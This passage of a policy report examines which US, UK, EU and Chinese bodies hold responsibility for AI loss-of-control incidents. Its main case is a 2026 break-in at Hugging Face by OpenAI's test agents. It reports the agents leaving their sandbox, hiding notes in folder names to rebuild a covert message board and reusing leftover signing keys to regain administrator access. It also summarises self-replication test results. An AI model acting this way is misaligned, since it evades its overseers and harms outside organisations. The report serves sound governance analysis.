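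The incident counts as a loss of control under a loose definition, because the agents acted well outside what OpenAI intended. It doesn't meet a strict definition, because OpenAI could stop the test within about a day once it understood what was happening. OpenAI reached that understanding 12 days after the renewed internet access and 55 days after the first access.

### What public bodies could do about it

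| Body | Known response | Relevant power | What the power reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department | Received Hugging Face's report; had announced no investigation by early autumn | Investigate and prosecute computer crime | The break-in, if a person is to blame |
| CISA | OpenAI's account of its initial response does not name it | Give orders to civilian federal agencies and advice to everyone else | Neither company's network, except by advice |
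| CAISI | OpenAI's account of its initial response does not name it | Test models by agreement | Possibly the cause, but it cannot halt a test |
| FTC | Confirmed an investigation of several AI companies | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Broken promises and poor precautions |
| Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry; a hearing discussed the hack | Demand evidence and propose laws | Either one, but only through new law |
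| State attorneys general | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Ask a court to change how a company works | The cause, if the court agrees |

In its account of the first response, OpenAI credits the security firm CrowdStrike, its lawyers and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. It does not mention a public body, though one could have helped without being named.

CISA's orders would not have applied to either company's own network. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that CISA's binding directives cover civilian federal agencies and private firms that run systems for the government. CAISI had an agreement with OpenAI to test major new models, but the model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so CAISI may never have been due to test it. Executive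 Order 14409 would not have solved this problem, because its review measures cyber skills and depends on companies volunteering their models.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence". TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions. A letter like this can embarrass a company into answering, and a committee can follow it with a subpoena, but neither can change how the company runs its tests.

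Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. The FTC could treat an unauthorised hack by a company's AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek a fine. Such a case would cover the company's precautions, and the FTC would not have to show that anyone intended the hack.

State officials went furthest. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August over OpenAI's alleged "complete lack of oversight" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama also belonged to a coalition of 15 states that had demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless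 it accepted third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out his two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta wants the court to order changes and to impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation.

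Bonta's complaint, on which no court has ruled, is also the best available indication of how common these events are. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those cases public. Most of these cases may not have involved a successful attack. Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. According to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it takes misalignment seriously, that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found.

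Bonta relied on broad laws that long predate AI agents, even though California has a newer law on frontier models. Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which makes that office one of the few in the country with a legal role in loss of control. But under the bill, a loss of control is such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but the July agents may not have met its conditions.

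State attorneys general had good reasons to move first. Most of them are elected, and voters can see a lawsuit against a famous company. They could also sue without AI staff or an appropriation for AI. However, a lawsuit can take years, and it starts only after something has gone wrong.

### Computer-crime law and an attacker without a motive

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges. But under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's staff didn't know they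 had until a week later.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing element of the crime, because an employee can form an intention. Courts can often hold a company responsible for a crime its employee commits on the job, but the law has no such rule for software. Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* reported that Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thought that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", it would be hard to attribute that to the company.

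Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the hacking law punishes reckless damage only by someone who got into the computer intentionally, so prosecutors would still have to find a person who meant to get in.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known it was possible. He thought that after several incidents, another one would be at least "knowing". His argument might even cover the July incident, since a team at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet in May. A court may not accept it, because knowing that an agent might break into something, which criminal lawyers usually call recklessness, is different from knowing that it is breaking into Hugging Face.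 Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not use the act as it stands to bring such a charge. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, seemed to rule out most of these cases. When Hawley asked him about the hacks at a congressional hearing, he called them "the new frontier" but said the bureau should go after people who create such models intending to commit a crime. That answer treats an unfamiliar problem as misuse, which the FBI knows how to handle, and it would leave out the July break-in. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was less restrictive, saying the department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law.

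Civil law fits better, because a court in a negligence case asks whether the company took reasonable care. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software firm Ivanti, compared the laboratories to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anybody but knowing that it could. The threat of damages might make a laboratory more careful, and Bessent told lawmakers that the companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed. But a court that awards damages doesn't monitor the laboratory's later tests.

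### Six agencies, each with part of the job

The table applies the five tests of ownership to the federal agencies most likely to be called on to respond. It rates them only on loss of control, so an agency can be strong in its own field and still do badly. FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, coordinates federal help after disasters.

| Agency | Mandate | Money | Staff | Authority to act | Answerable for |
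|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models for security risks | About $10 million, none set aside for this | About 30, with an acting director | None; companies agree to tests | Its testing, though to whom is unclear |
| NSA | Judges models' cyber skills; protects classified networks | Classified | Many cyber experts | Can order defences on military and classified systems | Those systems and the list of covered models |
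| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks | For cyber defence | Down by about a third | Can order civilian agencies to protect their systems | Federal networks |
| FBI | Investigates intrusions | For investigations | A cyber division | Search and arrest, with evidence of a crime | The criminal case |
| Energy Department | Nuclear security; AI for science | For its laboratories | Large scientific workforce | Its own laboratories and computers | Those laboratories |
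| FEMA | Disaster relief; planning for catastrophes | Mostly released after a disaster | Emergency managers | Coordinates aid once the president declares an emergency | The relief effort |

None of the six passes all five tests. The agencies with the strongest powers, the FBI and the NSA, can use them only on crimes or on the government's own systems. CAISI has the most relevant staff but almost no power. The Energy Department might be the most underrated candidate, though the June executive order gave it no task. Horizon notes that the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings and have run evaluations before, and that three of them have both classified facilities and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

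FEMA is the least specialised of the six, which is partly an advantage. The president can declare an emergency for any event in which states need federal help, so FEMA would not have to determine whether an AI system had attacked, malfunctioned or followed a criminal's instructions. It could feed people during a blackout caused by an AI agent, but it could not find or stop the agent.

### Two mandates from Congress

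Congress has twice given agencies duties that come close to this risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess risks that could set back or end civilisation, including accidental threats from emerging technologies. They had to report within a year and produce a new assessment every ten years. FEMA then had to supplement the government's emergency plans with one for keeping civilians safe and supplied in such a catastrophe, and test it in an exercise.

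The first duty was met late, in October 2024, when researchers at RAND, which runs a research centre for the department, published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and treats AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse. It is unclear whether FEMA has finished the plan or held the exercise. Even if it has, the act deals only with assessing and surviving a catastrophe, and gives nobody power over a laboratory where one might begin. A ten-year cycle also suits AI less well than it suits volcanoes, because AI changes much faster.

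In the second mandate, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and on reducing their risks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of that year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time.

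On paper, the committee has one of the broadest federal mandates on advanced AI, since the mandate mentions governance and risk and extends beyond present systems. But it concerns what the Pentagon should do with such systems, and does not make the committee responsible for a model that escapes from a private company. The committee owes Congress one report, and the Deputy Secretary would have to balance its work against the monthly reports on Hegseth's Pace-Setting Projects.

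### What preparedness studies find missing

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from RAND's European arm, found weaknesses in detecting an incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. Governments and developers had no shared definition of a loss of control and no agreed warning signs. OpenAI's responders faced similar gaps a year later, when they saw agents using a message board on 27 June and had no outside standard for when to stop the test or whom to call.

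Egan and her co-authors at CNAS found a similar gap in Washington. CISA has playbooks, step-by-step plans that federal agencies follow in a cyber emergency, and Trump's AI Action Plan ordered an update to cover AI. But the incident response section applies to confirmed or suspected malicious activity. In January 2025, CISA published a working definition of an "AI cybersecurity incident", which Egan and her co-authors treated as a starting point for a broader definition that would include failures of AI systems. An agency following the playbook could treat Hugging Face's intrusion as an attack. It would have had more trouble with the message board in May, because an outsider might not have seen anything malicious.

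The CNAS study also pointed to the lack of an official investigator. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, investigated and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the board finished only three major investigations, that its members worked part time and that it could not compel companies to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

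An official investigator would have chosen which dates to examine after the July break-in, but no such body exists, so OpenAI chose them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July for their 91-page independent analysis. Those dates leave out the internet access in May, the advice of 27 June and the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI was not hiding these events, since it described many of them itself.

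The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a related complaint in 2024 that the British government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. The Super Intelligence Force's committee on reporting may eventually provide one in the United States. Until then, the federal government depends on what companies disclose, what outsiders find and what state lawyers obtain by subpoena.

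Some security specialists doubt that loss of control needs its own plans. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar defences, such as isolating any system that runs code, giving each account as little access as possible and using credentials that soon expire. On this view, the agents were faster and more autonomous than human hackers but used the same methods. Egan and colleagues partly agree, since they think CISA's playbooks can be adapted now and later extended to other AI dangers.

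The July incident strongly supports this reply. Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone had told it who the attacker was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it revoked the stolen credentials and put stricter controls on its systems. It would have done the same against a human attacker. OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack with better isolation.

Ordinary security methods worked less well at OpenAI, where the agents were trained. On 5 and 6 July the company revoked credentials and closed the flaws it had found, but by 8 July agents had rebuilt their message board by hiding notes in folder names and had found another way out. OpenAI noted that it had trained these agents while the first message board was in use, so the training may have taught them to look for one. On 19 July agents running on a different model picked up signing keys and code that earlier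 agents had left behind and regained administrator access. California's complaint describes another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Monitors allegedly noticed it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

Under a cyber plan, responders remove the intruder and fix the vulnerability. When the intruder is the company's own model, they may also have to stop its use or training. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the internal model and of others derived from it. It made that decision on its own, and none of the six agencies in the table has a clear power to order an unwilling company to do the same.

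## Where the United Kingdom, the European Union and China put the risk

The European Commission has held a similar power since August 2026, at least over models that companies sell in Europe. Britain employs researchers who study loss of control full time, and a Chinese standards committee has made preventing it a principle of AI governance. These arrangements allow a rough test of the thesis that officials' positions shape what they notice. If it is right, a body whose mandate names loss of control should assign people to work on it, and they should continue that work when ministers' interests change.

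### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also had to help the AI industry grow. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, based on figures from Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute reports over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's entire staff is less than a third of that number.

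In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. techUK (2025), a trade association, described the change as a stronger focus on security risks. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the science secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the institute to the programme for AI growth he had just launched, saying none of it would be possible unless the government could mitigate AI's risks.

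Four months later Lutnick took "Safety" out of the American institute's name and told it to focus on demonstrable risks. The British institute had already dropped the word, but its research agenda of May 2025 still included AI alignment and control among its three priorities. It also had more specialists already working on the subject than the American institute did, which probably helped the work survive.

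In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described two lines of research at the AI Security Institute, one on capabilities that would help a model evade human control and one on how inclined models are to take misaligned actions. Both matter, because a model that can copy itself but never tries to is less dangerous than one that does. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for outside research. It has advertised for people to model particular scenarios step by step, such as a model deceiving its developer while the developer uses it internally.

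In April 2025 the institute's researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running without its developer's help. Its 20 families of tasks cover getting money and computing power, stealing a model's files, installing the copy and keeping it running. The best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. It could rent servers and copy files out of a weakly protected system, but it struggled with service providers' identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that no model then posed a credible threat of replicating itself. By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60 per cent on tests of self-replication, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. The tests are simplified, so a high score does not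 mean that a model could keep itself running outside a laboratory.

The institute's latest warning is broader. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote about companies that use AI to build their next models. They warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them.

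The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter on 30 November, explains the reasoning. As AI systems do more research, new capabilities may arrive faster, leaving people less time to measure them and test safeguards. Each generation of models would also have more influence over the next. But people still set research priorities and judge the results, and progress could slow as well as speed up. According to a summary in Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

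### Who in Whitehall has to act

The institute tests models by agreement and cannot order a company to do anything. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of a Lords debate in June, a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Early access lets the institute warn ministers, but it relies on others to act on the warning.

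British officials know who owns most risks. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the "lead government department" model, in which a department owns each risk in the national assessment. That department estimates how likely and how serious the risk is, and makes sure that response and recovery plans exist. The health department leads on pandemics, for example. This is close to ownership in the sense used here, since everyone knows in advance which minister has to explain a failure.

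The model works only if the risk is on the list. The government assesses national risks in a classified document and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the edition of 14 July contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios. The government treats AI separately, as a "chronic" risk like climate change, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The guide's list of the most significant risks includes pandemics, floods and power cuts, but not an AI system that escapes control. Its discussion of AI is mostly about dependence on vulnerable technology and faster, easier cyber attacks. The classified version may go further, because the government leaves some highly sensitive matters out of the public one.

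Classifying AI as a chronic risk affects who has to think about it. Departments that own acute risks must show how chronic ones, including AI, could make them worse. An energy official would therefore consider an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, but this exercise makes nobody responsible for a model escaping. Yet the guide defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-bound event that needs a sudden emergency response, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents fits that definition well.

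DSIT seemed the natural owner of the risk until the summer of 2026. In February Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) made no promise but said that DSIT's own register of AI risks included them. DSIT received two further questions, one on how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition, and one on which mechanisms coordinated preparations across government. Narayan answered both with the same four paragraphs on the risk, the institute's research, the Alignment Project and possible legislation. He did not define loss of control or name any coordinating mechanism.

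Then the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July. The fact sheet does not mention DSIT's register of AI risks. The Cabinet Office presumably inherited the register, which would give it the strongest claim to be the lead department.

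The reorganisation separated AI from some closely related work. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the Sovereign AI Unit went to the business department. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned the Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that cyber security had gone to a department whose main remit did not include it, and wondered whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated. Coordination would matter if an AI escaped, because the institute's researchers would need to work quickly with the National Cyber Security Centre.

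Burnham has since taken personal charge. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed largely peripheral for him when he took office in July. By late November he had received the directors' letter, and a cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said AI tools had assisted the attack. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also sets out his plan for an international agreement in 2027 on keeping humans in control of AI.

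The recent Budget also gave £500 million to several purposes, including testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street has not said how much will go to testing, or to work on misalignment in particular. Ministers had earlier committed £1.6 billion to AI capability, through Britain's own AI companies and hardware.

Burnham's decisions count against a strong version of the thesis. A body that studies misalignment gained a place next to the prime minister, and its warning helped change what he talked about. But he moved it as part of a reorganisation meant mainly to promote growth, and the cyber attack may have influenced him as much as the letter. The new arrangement also gives one office competing aims. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, that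 will share the institute's office and use AI to boost growth and public services. If the institute advised delaying a useful model, Burnham would have to weigh that advice against the taskforce's work.

### The EU's power over model developers

The EU has written loss of control into its rules for companies. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. According to The Next Web, the Commission's guidance names four such risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, self-replication and deception among the causes.

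Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the act binds them either way. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has five days to send a first report after learning of a serious cyber security breach involving its model, including one in which the model copies itself out of the developer's systems.

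Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, describe loss of control as a matter of degree. This suits a regulator better than a single strict definition because a developer can report a small failure without having to decide whether it was the start of a catastrophe.

The Commission's AI Office oversees these duties. They took effect in August 2025, but it had to wait until 2 August 2026 to enforce them. It can now proceed in steps, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out:

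- It can request documents and information from a developer.
- It can obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it.
- It can require the developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk.
- It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The act also lets the Commission restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the European market. No US agency has an equivalent power designed for frontier models, although Commerce achieved something similar with export controls.

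Even if its powers had started earlier, the AI Office might not have been able to stop the July break-in. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. This exclusion probably covers the internal model that did most of the damage. The AI Office would have had a better case for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved, but an order to withdraw a product from Europe would not by itself halt a test in California.

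The AI Office is also short of staff. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, who said that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain has more researchers but lacks the EU's strong powers to compel companies.

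The mandate has at least led officials to buy expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and one of the six contracts was for modelling and evaluating loss of control. The thesis predicts this, because the code names the risk and the office responsible for the code must judge companies' assessments of it.

The AI Office, which belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, also promotes AI, however. Alongside its safety unit, it has staff who fund AI research and help European firms develop and adopt AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission has been pushing hard for technological sovereignty, and that enforcement could worsen its tense relations with American companies. Most frontier developers are American, so strict enforcement would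 hurt European industry less than American industry. But a company under investigation could call the enforcement protectionist, and the Commission might hold back to avoid a trade dispute. The promotional role could therefore make the office either stricter or more lenient, depending on whose model it is examining.

### China's regulators and the fear of losing control

In China several powerful bodies share AI policy:

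- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public generative AI services. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more weight than an ordinary regulator.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and writes technical standards for it.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and oversees research ethics.
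- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and pursues cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage.

The clearest official statement on loss of control comes from TC260, a standards committee through which the CAC exercises influence. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* dates the framework to 15 September 2025 and describes its main changes as a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them. The first edition, in 2024, had already said that AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. The second edition made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

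In China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap". He thought the core objective had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In a commentary on the CAC's website, he wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The fact that the regulator published this suggests that the subject is respectable in Beijing, though it doesn't show how high a priority it is.

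Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat China's AI Safety Governance Framework as the fullest account of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers see AI's dangers. They found growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has held back from issuing new binding AI rules since those on generative AI, and instead maintains its influence through annual updates from the standards committee TC260. In its view, many of the lively academic debates on AI governance have had little effect on policy.

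The CAC's binding work is closer to its original mission. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it normally has to register the service and show that its output meets the authorities' requirements, many of which concern political content. The CAC mainly regulates online speech, and it has built its tests around models' output. This fits the idea of an organisational frame, although the Party's leaders also want control over political content and would probably demand it from any agency.

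Some state-backed Chinese researchers do test for loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published evaluations of frontier models that covered self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. None of the models crossed the laboratory's red lines, but some reached a level at which it advised stronger precautions. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of laboratories, universities and think tanks. One member belongs to the industry ministry. China can send the network's experts to international meetings, but the network has no regulatory power.

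There is little evidence of rivalry among the Chinese agencies. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that held companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. The final version, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July, required only effective measures to improve the data and included much more about encouraging innovation. The bureaucratic politics model would predict such a change once ministries that promote industry joined the bargaining, but companies' complaints during the public consultation or the leadership's worries about the economy could also explain it. In December 2024 the industry ministry created its own AI standards committee, whose work overlaps with TC260's. The two committees may be competing for turf or may have divided the work amicably.

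Allison and Eden could check their accounts of American agencies against declassified papers and interviews with officials. Outsiders studying the Chinese agencies have the published rules and a few hints, but cannot see the agencies' arguments, how much each spends on misalignment, or whether the security ministries have studied systems that escape control. A Chinese laboratory may also have had an incident like OpenAI's that it reported privately or not at all.

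### Does a mandate create attention?

| Government | Main civilian body | Where loss of control appears | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI | In none of the tasks assigned to it | None; testing by agreement |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | In its research priorities | None; testing by agreement |
| European Union | AI Office | In the code for general-purpose models | Information, access, corrective measures and fines |
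| China | CAC, with TC260 | In a non-binding framework | Registration and control of public services |

This comparison mostly supports the idea that mandates affect whether agencies work on loss of control. The British and European bodies whose tasks include loss of control have researchers or contracts devoted to it, while NIST left it out of its case for a larger CAISI. China fits this pattern less well, since TC260 has named loss of control as a danger but the best-known Chinese tests come from a laboratory.

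All four systems have the same gap for models that a company keeps in its laboratory. Trump's review covers only models that companies volunteer. The EU's definition leaves out research prototypes, and China's generative AI rules do not apply to models that an organisation develops without offering them to the public. The British institute can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Governments usually regulate a technology when it reaches customers, because that is when most harm occurs and when officials can see it. The gap is therefore unlikely to result only from how Washington divides responsibility among its agencies.

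Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Rishi Sunak's government created the British institute in 2023, months after hundreds of scientists and executives had publicly compared the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers were already worried, so they gave the institute its mandate and hired people who shared their concern. Those people might have studied misalignment wherever they worked. In the EU, too, experts worried about loss of control helped write the code that now obliges the AI Office to deal with it.

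The British institute's change of name in 2025 altered its public emphasis but left most of its staff in place, and they went on studying alignment and control. This is weak evidence that staff could matter more than a mandate, because ministers also approved a research agenda that included the work, so the mandate never really went away. A better test would be an agency that lost the task but kept the staff, or one that was given the task without asking for it.

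Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the governments also differ. In the EU, the Commission enforces a law that member states negotiated, whereas a British prime minister can abolish a department quickly, and Chinese agencies answer to a party that does not have to explain itself in public. National interest could also explain part of the pattern. Britain and the EU have fewer frontier developers to protect than the United States does, so their officials are freer to focus on what might go wrong.

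## Is agency position really the cause? Rival explanations

The comparison of four governments does not show whether mandates make officials attend to loss of control or officials who already worry about it write the mandates. Critics of Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis raised a similar problem, arguing that he had credited agencies with choices the president made. If they are right, making a different agency responsible for the risk will change little unless the president wants a change.

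### The president picks the players

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) argued that a president is much more than one bargainer among several. He appoints agency heads, who mostly share his outlook, and can dismiss them. He decides whose advice he hears. He can also cut an agency's budget or give its work to someone else, so an agency head who wants money and autonomy has good reason to want what the president wants.

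Allison had blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force for the ten days it took to photograph the missiles in Cuba. Krasner reviewed the evidence and attributed only five of those days to the quarrel, because a U-2 set out on 9 October but turned back with engine failure, and bad weather then caused more delay. He thought Kennedy's most important decision, to reject inaction and diplomacy, reflected Kennedy's own values. On 27 October, after the loss of a U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy also overruled his committee's decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base.

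Officials' jobs were a poor guide to their views in other cases too. In 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy in Vietnam, while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives. Krasner added that if agencies mostly repeat their routines, policy should change only in small steps, so routines don't explain President Nixon's visit to China.

He also thought the theory was dangerous because it gives leaders an excuse. Voters cannot sensibly punish a president for what an uncontrollable bureaucracy did. Similarly, a president who neglected the risk of losing control of AI could blame the lack of a responsible agency, even though the president is best placed to designate one.

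Krasner conceded that agencies can set policy on matters the president ignores, and that they may carry out his orders badly even when he is watching. Kennedy told the Navy to pull its blockade line in from 800 miles to 500 to give Khrushchev more time, but the ships apparently did not move promptly.

The political scientist Robert Art made a related objection in 1973, discussed in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992). Senior officials often share a view of the world, and bargaining explains little if everybody wants the same thing. When the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic, for example, the main decision-makers all agreed to use force once they saw that nothing less would work. Hegseth, Lutnick and Trump have all described AI as a contest with foreign rivals, and perhaps they would do so from any post.

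### A model with too many parts

Bendor and Hammond examined the assumptions behind Allison's models by sorting theories of policymaking according to how many people decide, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's organisational process and bureaucratic politics models could both fall into the same category, in which several imperfectly rational people have conflicting goals and incomplete information. Evidence for one model may therefore also support the other.

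"Rethinking Allison's Models" called the bureaucratic politics model "an analytical kitchen sink" because it includes personality, old commitments and personal debts as well as agency position. A theorist can use the model to attribute an admiral's defense of the Navy to his post, and a Secretary of Defense's disagreement with his own generals to his character. Because the model can explain both loyalty to an agency and dissent from it, it does not predict which one to expect.

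They also criticize Allison for not clearly separating conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs, a distinction that bears directly on AI. Two officials may both want to protect the country but disagree about whether an AI agent could escape its developers. A convincing test might settle that disagreement, but a bigger budget would not.

Bendor and Hammond also questioned whether unreliable parts make an unreliable organisation. The Navy office that built the Polaris missile had several teams develop the same key component. If n teams work independently and each has a probability p of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By the same formula, if six agencies each have only a 20 per cent chance of noticing the early signs of a loss of control, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent.

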